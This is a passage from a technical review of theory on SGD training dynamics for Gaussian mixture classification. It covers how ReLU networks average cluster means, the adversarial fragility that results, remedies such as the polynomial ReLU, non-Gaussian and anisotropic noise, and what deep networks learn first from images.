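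Mignacco and Urbani (2021), in *The effective noise of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, used the theory to measure how random SGD is. When the training set is too large for a perfect fit, SGD settles into a steady jitter around the unique minimum. They assign this jitter a temperature by comparing the weights' fluctuations with their response to a small push. The temperature rises with the step size. It is highest at intermediate batch sizes and falls towards zero for full batches and for very small ones.

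When a perfect fit is possible, training stops once it reaches one, so Mignacco and Urbani instead measured the distance between the endpoints of two runs that start from the same point but draw different batches. This distance depends on the batch size in the same way. Noisier runs also ended with fewer support vectors, the training examples that lie exactly on the margin. They interpreted this as a sign of a more robust solution.

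In 2020 Mignacco and colleagues expected the method to extend to networks with a small hidden layer, but left that for later. In 2024, a rigorous derivation of the method's equations covered shallow networks trained for a fixed number of steps on large batches. *High-Dimensional Limit of Stochastic Gradient Flow via Dynamical Mean-Field Theory* (2026) derives such equations rigorously for both shallow networks and single-layer models. *High-dimensional learning dynamics of multi-pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in multi-index models* (2026) does the same for models whose output depends on a few projections of the input, and recovers simpler equations like those of online SGD when n/d grows large.

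The second of these papers also finds that reusing examples can change which directions SGD can learn from a number of examples proportional to d. This depends on the information exponent for online SGD and on the *generative exponent* for multi-pass SGD. The generative exponent is the lowest information exponent that any transformation of the labels can achieve. Reuse doesn't help in this way with XOR, because the points x and −x are equally likely and have the same label. No transformation of the labels can therefore produce a first-order pull towards μ, and the exponent stays at two.

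These papers give equations for hidden layers, and these equations must be solved numerically to find what each neuron does. For an XOR mixture, the solution would have to track correlations over time for every pair of neurons. It would show how often repeated passes leave a mean that no neuron has learned.

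## Do the results carry over to many clusters per class and to less ideal data?

In the XOR mixture, a ReLU neuron cannot respond to both clusters of a label, because they lie on opposite sides of the origin. The clusters of a real category need not be arranged this way. When a label has several clusters with perpendicular means, a neuron that points between the means responds to all of them. Gradient descent on ReLU networks tends to find such neurons. The resulting network is accurate, but its neurons may not point at any class mean.

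### One neuron for several clusters

Take three equally likely clusters with perpendicular means μ₁, μ₂ and μ₃ of length 1. The first two have label 1 and the third has label 0. At a small random start, a neuron is active on about half of each cluster unless the clusters are extremely tight. The average gradient then moves its weights, in units of the step size, by

(v_i/12)(μ₁ + μ₂ − μ₃).

A neuron with a positive output weight soon becomes active on nearly all of the first two clusters and silent on the third. The pull on it is then (v_i/6)(μ₁ + μ₂) until the error shrinks. Both means pull equally hard, so the neuron ends up halfway between them, 45 degrees from each. Neurons with negative output weights move towards μ₃. Up to a constant factor, the trained network computes

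f(x) = max(x·μ₁ + x·μ₂, 0) − max(x·μ₃, 0).

This network satisfies the span condition but not the matching condition, and it is accurate. At λ = 10 it misclassifies about 3.5% of points, compared with 1.6% for the nearest-mean rule. At λ = 100 both error rates are below one in a hundred million.

However, small deliberate changes to the input can make it misclassify points. In coordinates along the three means, μ₁ is (1, 0, 0), and the score there is 1. Subtracting a third from each of the first two coordinates and adding a third to the last gives (2/3, −1/3, 1/3), where the score is zero, so any further step in this direction changes the label. This point is 1/√3, or 0.58, away from μ₁ and 1.0 away from μ₃, so the nearest-mean rule still classifies it correctly. That rule first fails halfway between μ₁ and μ₃, at a distance of 0.71 from μ₁.

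Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, made the same comparison for k clusters with perpendicular means. For a network that averages the means of each label, the critical size of the change is 1/√k. A network with one neuron per mean and a suitable activation function withstands changes up to almost 0.71 for any k. Both results require λ to be much larger than k² log k.

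| Clusters k | Averaging network fails at | One neuron per mean fails at |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.71 |

The perturbation that makes the averaging network misclassify an input moves that input slightly away from every mean of its own label and slightly towards every mean of the other label. Each shift is only 1/k, but the averaging neurons add them up. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) proves that ReLU networks trained on such clusters are fragile, although much more robust ReLU networks exist. The perturbation in the proof depends only on the data distribution, so an attacker does not need to know the trained network.

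### Gradient descent provably averages

Min and Vidal conjectured that gradient descent from small initial weights leads a ReLU network to the averaging solution. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a network whose output weights are fixed, half of them positive and half negative. Gradient descent on the whole training set trains the hidden weights and each neuron's constant term. The k means are perpendicular, and both labels cover a comparable number of clusters. The means have length √d and the noise has variance 1, which corresponds to λ = d.

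The theorem states that every neuron with a positive output weight converges to the sum of the label-1 means, and every other neuron to the sum of the label-0 means, with errors that vanish relative to the length of the weights. The network's accuracy is nearly perfect on clean data but nearly zero under perturbations whose size, relative to the length of the means, is a constant times 1/√k.

The number of neurons is proportional to k, so the network could have covered every mean individually. Extra width therefore doesn't prevent averaging, although it kept the XOR networks from failing.

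For k clusters, the assumptions require a dimension of at least order k¹⁰ and at least order k⁷ examples, which is far from practical sizes. Ignoring constants, a dimension of 3,072 would allow only two clusters. Li and colleagues nevertheless observed averaging in a simulation with ten clusters, dimension 3,072, ten neurons and 1,000 examples. Each neuron's weights had nearly the same angle with all five means of its own label.

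### Averaging needs smaller weights

A calculation from the section on regularisation shows why weight decay favours the shortcut. Suppose a label covers m clusters and the network needs a score of a at each of their centres. If a neuron points at the average of the m means, only 1/√m of its length lies along each mean, so it needs a strength v‖W‖ of a√m. Using one neuron per mean requires a strength of a for each neuron, or am in total. The weight decay penalty is β times the total strength, so averaging reduces it by a factor of √m.

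Averaging neurons also survive stronger weight decay. The threshold is p/2 for a neuron that responds to one cluster of probability p, and √m·p/2 for a neuron that responds to m such clusters. With ten equally likely clusters, five per label, the threshold is 0.05 for a neuron that responds to one cluster and 0.11 for a neuron that responds to all five clusters of a label.

Even without weight decay, training on the logistic loss is biased towards small weights in the long run, because gradient descent with tiny steps drifts towards solutions that separate the training data with the widest margin for the size of their weights. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* uses this property. Its result describes the end of training, for any starting weights from which the network learns to classify its training set correctly.

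The size of the initial weights matters more during training, at least when the clusters are nearly free of noise. In the three-cluster example, half of the neurons with positive output weights then start on the positive side of only one of μ₁ and μ₂. They never respond to the other cluster, so they turn towards a single mean. Neurons that respond to both clusters average the two means and grow √2 times as fast, so they dominate if the initial weights are tiny. By the time these have grown 10,000-fold, the single-mean neurons have grown about 680-fold and each contributes less than 1% as much. If the fast neurons need to grow only tenfold, each single-mean neuron still contributes about a quarter as much as a fast one.

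With more noise, this selection is unnecessary. At λ = d, a neuron that starts on the wrong side of μ₂ is typically still active on about 16% of that cluster, and these examples move it to the correct side.

### An activation function that separates the means

Min and Vidal proposed changing the activation function so that averaging no longer pays. Their polynomial ReLU replaces max(W·x, 0) by

max(W·x, 0)^p / ‖W‖^(p−1).

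At p = 1 this is the ordinary ReLU. For an input x of length 1, it equals the ReLU response multiplied by the cosine of the angle between W and x, raised to the power p − 1. A larger p therefore weakens a neuron's response to inputs that are not close to its direction.

The same factor appears in the pull on a neuron. Early in training, a neuron between μ₁ and μ₂, 30 degrees from μ₁ and 60 degrees from μ₂, is subject to the following pulls, omitting common factors.

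| Exponent p | Pull on the neuron | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | μ₁ + μ₂ | turns towards the average |
| 2 | 0.87μ₁ + 0.50μ₂ | keeps its direction |
| 3 | 0.75μ₁ + 0.25μ₂ | turns towards μ₁ |

At p = 2 the pull is parallel to the neuron's own weights, so p = 2 separates the two outcomes. The strength calculation gives the same threshold, because at a fixed strength the summed response of an averaging neuron to its m clusters is m^(1−p/2) times that of a neuron at one mean, a factor that exceeds 1 only when p is below 2.

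In 2024 Min and Vidal proved only parts of this picture, for training data made up of the exact cluster centres. During the early phase, a ReLU neuron that comes close to the average direction stays close to it. When p is at least 3, a neuron outside a small neighbourhood of the average direction never enters that neighbourhood.

Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, follow training to the end on noisy data from a Gaussian mixture model (GMM). They prove that for p above 2 and sufficiently tight clusters, gradient descent with infinitely small steps reaches a network with nearly the best possible robustness. The proof assumes squared error, equally many training examples from every cluster, a small initialization with |v_i| = ‖W_i‖, and a further condition on the initial weights.

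They also show that no classifier can be robust beyond a radius of 0.71. Shifting any point from a label-1 cluster by the difference between a label-0 mean and its own cluster's mean gives a point √2 away that is as likely in the label-0 cluster as the original is in its own. An attacker can move either point to their midpoint, 0.71 away, where the classifier's answer must be wrong for one of them.

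In a simulation with d = 2,000 and twenty clusters, twelve with one label and eight with the other, the network with the polynomial ReLU (p = 3) came close to this limit. A ReLU network with one hidden layer, a deeper ReLU network, a tanh network and logistic regression all fell well short.

### Finer labels and fixed thresholds

Li and colleagues found that ReLU neurons do learn individual means when the training labels identify the cluster. They gave the network one output per cluster, with a fixed group of neurons feeding each output, and trained it with cross-entropy. Every neuron converges to the mean of its cluster. Summing the probabilities of the clusters in each class gives a classifier that withstands perturbations of a constant fraction, independent of k, of the means' length.

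The finer labels alone do not guarantee this outcome. Li and colleagues constructed another network that fits the cluster labels almost perfectly but is as fragile as the averaging network. Each of its neurons points at its own mean plus the sum of all means in the same class. Gradient descent avoids this solution because, when each cluster has its own output, examples from other clusters never pull a neuron towards their means.

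With only class labels, a threshold on each neuron can have a similar effect. *Provable Guarantees for Neural Networks via Gradient Feature Learning* uses neurons that are active only when W·x exceeds an untrained constant. If the clusters are tight and the constant is twice the typical initial size of W·μ, then with three clusters, 6.5% of random neurons are active on exactly one cluster and 0.15% on two or more. The first gradient on a neuron that is active on only one cluster lies along that cluster's mean. Without a threshold, half of the neurons are active on at least two clusters, and their gradients mix the means.

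An illustration in the same paper, with three clusters in three dimensions, shows the gradients at a random start falling into three narrow cones, each centred on one cluster mean. Two further features of the training scheme help preserve this pattern. Neurons start in groups whose outputs cancel, so the initial score is exactly zero and every example has the same influence, and each step uses fresh examples. The resulting guarantee concerns the trained network's loss, and is weaker than the theorems that locate every neuron. However, it allows up to about 2d clusters, far more than Li and colleagues' proof.

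The constant terms in Li and colleagues' binary network are trainable but start close to zero and stay small, so they never act as thresholds. This fits Min and Vidal's remark that a robust ReLU network with suitable constant terms exists, but gradient descent with tiny steps does not find it.

| Source | Directions that training favours | Activation | Thresholds | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | average of each class | ReLU | trained, stay small | classes |
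| Li and colleagues | individual means | ReLU | none | clusters |
| Min and Vidal (2025) | individual means | polynomial ReLU, p > 2 | none | classes |
| *Provable Guarantees for Neural Networks via Gradient Feature Learning* | individual means | ReLU | fixed, not zero | classes |

The angle between the means matters too. Simsek et al. (2025), in *Learning Gaussian Multi-Index Models with Gradient Flow*, study a regression problem in which the target depends on k hidden directions and the inputs have no clusters. When the directions are perpendicular, on the order of k log k neurons are enough to find all of them, as in the coupon collector's problem. If every pair of directions has the same positive inner product, the average direction is a saddle point when that product is below c/(c + k), where c is a constant, and a minimum when it is above. This threshold shrinks as k grows, so with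 many directions even a slight overlap can make the average direction stable. None of these papers proves the same for a mixture, but means that share a common component would plausibly favour averaging there as well.

### Averaging on images

Li and colleagues looked for averaging in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They replaced the last layer of a deep network already trained on the ten categories with a small ReLU network, then retrained the last two layers. With ten labels, the weights belonging to each output pointed mainly at the average internal representation of one category. When they merged the categories into two classes of five, each neuron's weights overlapped about equally with all five categories of its class.

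They also trained deep networks from scratch, on CIFAR-10 with the two merged classes and on handwritten digits labelled even or odd. Networks trained with all ten labels, with their outputs merged into two classes afterwards, lost less accuracy as adversarial perturbations grew than networks trained with only two labels. The theory predicts this, but finer labels also add information about the images, so the gain in robustness could have other causes too.

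Min and Vidal tested the polynomial ReLU on the same even-or-odd task with 500 hidden neurons. Robustness increased with p, and networks with p above 1 were slightly more accurate on unperturbed digits than the ReLU network. However, the neurons did not learn individual digits, so the mechanism in the theorem cannot fully explain the improvement. Min and Vidal suggest that the polynomial ReLU network was more robust because its hidden responses varied along more directions than those of the ReLU network. They found a similar advantage on 256 object categories merged into ten arbitrary groups.

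### Noise that is not Gaussian

All these theorems assume Gaussian noise. Gheissari and Jagannath show that this assumption matters little for the deterministic effective dynamics. A neuron's input from the noise is a sum of d terms, one per coordinate. If no weight is much larger than the others and the noise coordinates are independent, this sum is nearly Gaussian by the central limit theorem, whatever the distribution of a single coordinate.

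Their proof replaces the noise coordinates with Gaussian ones, one at a time. The first two moments match, so each replacement changes the averages in the dynamics by order |w|³, where w is the weight on that coordinate. If all weights have size 1/√d, the changes add up to about 1/√d, or 0.03 at d = 1,000. If one coordinate has all the weight, the total is of order 1 and the argument fails. Much of the proof therefore shows that SGD keeps the weights spread out if they start that way.

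The theorem requires every coordinate of the means and the initial weights to be at most d^(−1/2+ζ) in size, for some ζ below 1/8. At d = 1,000 this bound is at most 0.075, while the largest coordinate of a random unit vector is about 0.11. Taken literally, a random start meets the condition only once d reaches a few hundred thousand, so the theorem describes the limit of large d and gives no error bound for small networks. The noise must also have many finite moments, at least 24 for logistic regression, which rules out heavy tails.

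When the noise isn't Gaussian, the error rate can depend on how evenly μ is spread over the coordinates. Suppose the noise in each coordinate is 1/√λ or −1/√λ, independently and with equal probability. If μ points along the first coordinate, the first coordinate of a point from the cluster at μ is 1 ± 1/√λ. This is always positive for λ above 1, so its sign perfectly separates two clusters at μ and −μ. If μ is spread evenly over 1,000 coordinates, the projection on μ is nearly Gaussian, and at λ = 4 its sign is wrong for about 2.3% of points, as with Gaussian noise.

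Even then a perfect classifier exists. Each coordinate takes only four values, two for each cluster, so the exact value of one coordinate identifies the cluster. By the universality theorem, SGD on a smooth network does not find this rule within a number of steps proportional to d, because it follows the same path as it does with Gaussian noise, where no such rule exists.

Gheissari and Jagannath use a counterexample from phase retrieval to prove that the spread-out start is necessary. The vector to be recovered is spread out, but the learned weights start on one coordinate. The initial pull on the length of the weights is proportional to E[x⁴] − 1, where x is that coordinate of the input. This quantity is 2 for Gaussian inputs and 0 for inputs that are ±1 with equal probability, which have the same variance. The training paths for the two kinds of input therefore separate immediately, except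 possibly at one step size.

The universality also fails for the small random motion near a fixed point, even when everything is spread out. When the noise is skewed (its third moment is not zero), the central limit theorem has an error of order 1/√d, which is too small to affect the deterministic equations. Near a fixed point, however, the overlaps are also of order 1/√d, so the error adds a drift of the same size as the other terms. Gheissari and Jagannath prove this for a regression problem whose random start is such a point.

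The XOR problem also starts at such a point, but a rough calculation suggests that the extra drift from skewed noise cancels there at order 1/√d. The noise has the same distribution for both labels, and with a small initialization, the two labels contribute to the gradient with opposite signs. The drift should therefore not bias whether a neuron moves toward μ or −μ.

The universality theorem assumes independent coordinates, which images don't have because neighbouring pixels have similar values. Gheissari and Jagannath allow the noise distribution to vary between clusters and coordinates as long as the variances agree, but they leave more general dependence between coordinates as an open question.

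### Noise that differs across directions

When some directions are noisier than others, the class mean is no longer the best direction for a classifier. Suppose two clusters lie at μ and −μ with μ = (1, 1)/√2, and the noise variance is 1 in the first coordinate and 0.1 in the second. A linear classifier along μ misclassifies 8.9% of points. Dividing each coordinate of μ by its noise variance gives the best direction, which is proportional to (1, 10) and 39 degrees away from μ. A classifier along it misclassifies 0.95%. In general, the best direction is Σ⁻¹μ, where Σ is the noise covariance. This is known as Fisher's linear discriminant.

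Collins-Woodfin and Seroussi (2026), in *Exact Dynamics of Multi-class Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derive the path of online SGD for such data. Each cluster can have its own covariance matrix, as long as they all share the same principal directions, and the number of clusters can grow like log d. A few summary statistics are no longer enough, because the overlap with the mean changes at a different rate in each direction. For two symmetric clusters, the equations track two numbers per principal direction, or 2,000 at d = 1,000.

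Their theorem covers many smooth losses that depend on a few projections of the input, including non-convex ones. In their setting, SGD changes only the weights that multiply the input, so the theorem would apply to a network with a hidden layer only if the output weights stayed fixed. Their two worked examples, logistic regression and least squares, have no hidden layer.

In one logistic regression example, each cluster has noise of variance 0 or 1 in each principal direction. A quarter of the directions are noise-free in both clusters and contain a quarter of the squared length of μ. The weights first align with μ, about as fast as when all directions are equally noisy. They then turn slowly towards the part of μ in the noise-free directions, and the classifier improves as its alignment with μ falls. This part is half as long as μ, so the alignment ends at 1/2. The weights' distance from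 the noise-free directions shrinks only like 1/log t, where t is the number of examples per dimension, while the loss falls like 1/t.

A more realistic example lets the noise variance in direction j be (j/d)^a, and the squared overlap of μ with this direction be (j/d)^b/d. The outcome changes at a = b + 1:

- For a below b + 1, even the best classifier has an error bounded away from zero as d grows. The loss of SGD levels off, as with equal noise.
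- For a above b + 1, μ has enough weight in the quiet directions that the best error goes to zero with d. SGD uses these directions, and its loss keeps falling like a power of t.

The lowest possible error differs greatly between the regimes. In two simulated cases with a = 1.2 and d = 1,000, it is 16% for b = 1.2 and about 0.002% for b = 0. The results on long-run behaviour assume that the average logistic residuals stay close to a typical value throughout training. Collins-Woodfin and Seroussi support this assumption with simulations and heuristics but do not prove it.

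### What networks learn first from real images

The two stages in the noise-free example, first the mean and then the low-noise directions, also appear when the data are not Gaussian. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2023) trained a single neuron to separate two classes that are uniform on two rectangles, with Gaussian noise in the other coordinates. The weights first turned towards the difference between the class means, then towards Fisher's linear discriminant, and finally towards the line that separates the rectangles perfectly.

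An expansion of the average gradient in powers of the weights explains this order. When the weights are small, only the class means contribute. The covariances enter in the next term. The first statistic that distinguishes the rectangles from Gaussian clusters is of fourth order, and it contributes only once the weights have grown further.

To test whether deep networks behave the same way, Refinetti and colleagues replaced the CIFAR-10 training images with artificial ones. They fitted one Gaussian to each of the ten categories, matching its mean and covariance, and drew training images from this mixture. They also used two sets of more realistic images made by generative models. They trained a deep convolutional network on each set from the same initial weights and measured its accuracy on the real test images throughout training.

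| Training images | Steps for which accuracy matched training on real images |
|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture | about 50 |
| Adversarial generator, one per category | about 1,000 |
| Diffusion model | about 2,000 |

Images drawn from the mixture look like coloured blur, but for the first 50 steps, a network trained on them did as well on real photographs as one trained on the photographs themselves. Refinetti and colleagues found the same order of learning in other convolutional networks, vision transformers and networks pretrained on a larger image collection.

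This experiment supports using a Gaussian mixture to model early training on images, but it gives weaker support for the claim that the network learns the means first. The Gaussian images match both the mean and the covariance of each category, so the experiment cannot show which of the two the network uses first. The evidence for that order comes from the single-neuron analysis, and Collins-Woodfin and Seroussi's later theory of logistic regression agrees with it. The experiment also compares only accuracies, so it doesn't show where the neurons' weights are. Finally, the Gaussian images use one Gaussian per category, so they lack the clusters within a category that determine whether neurons learn the individual cluster means or their average.
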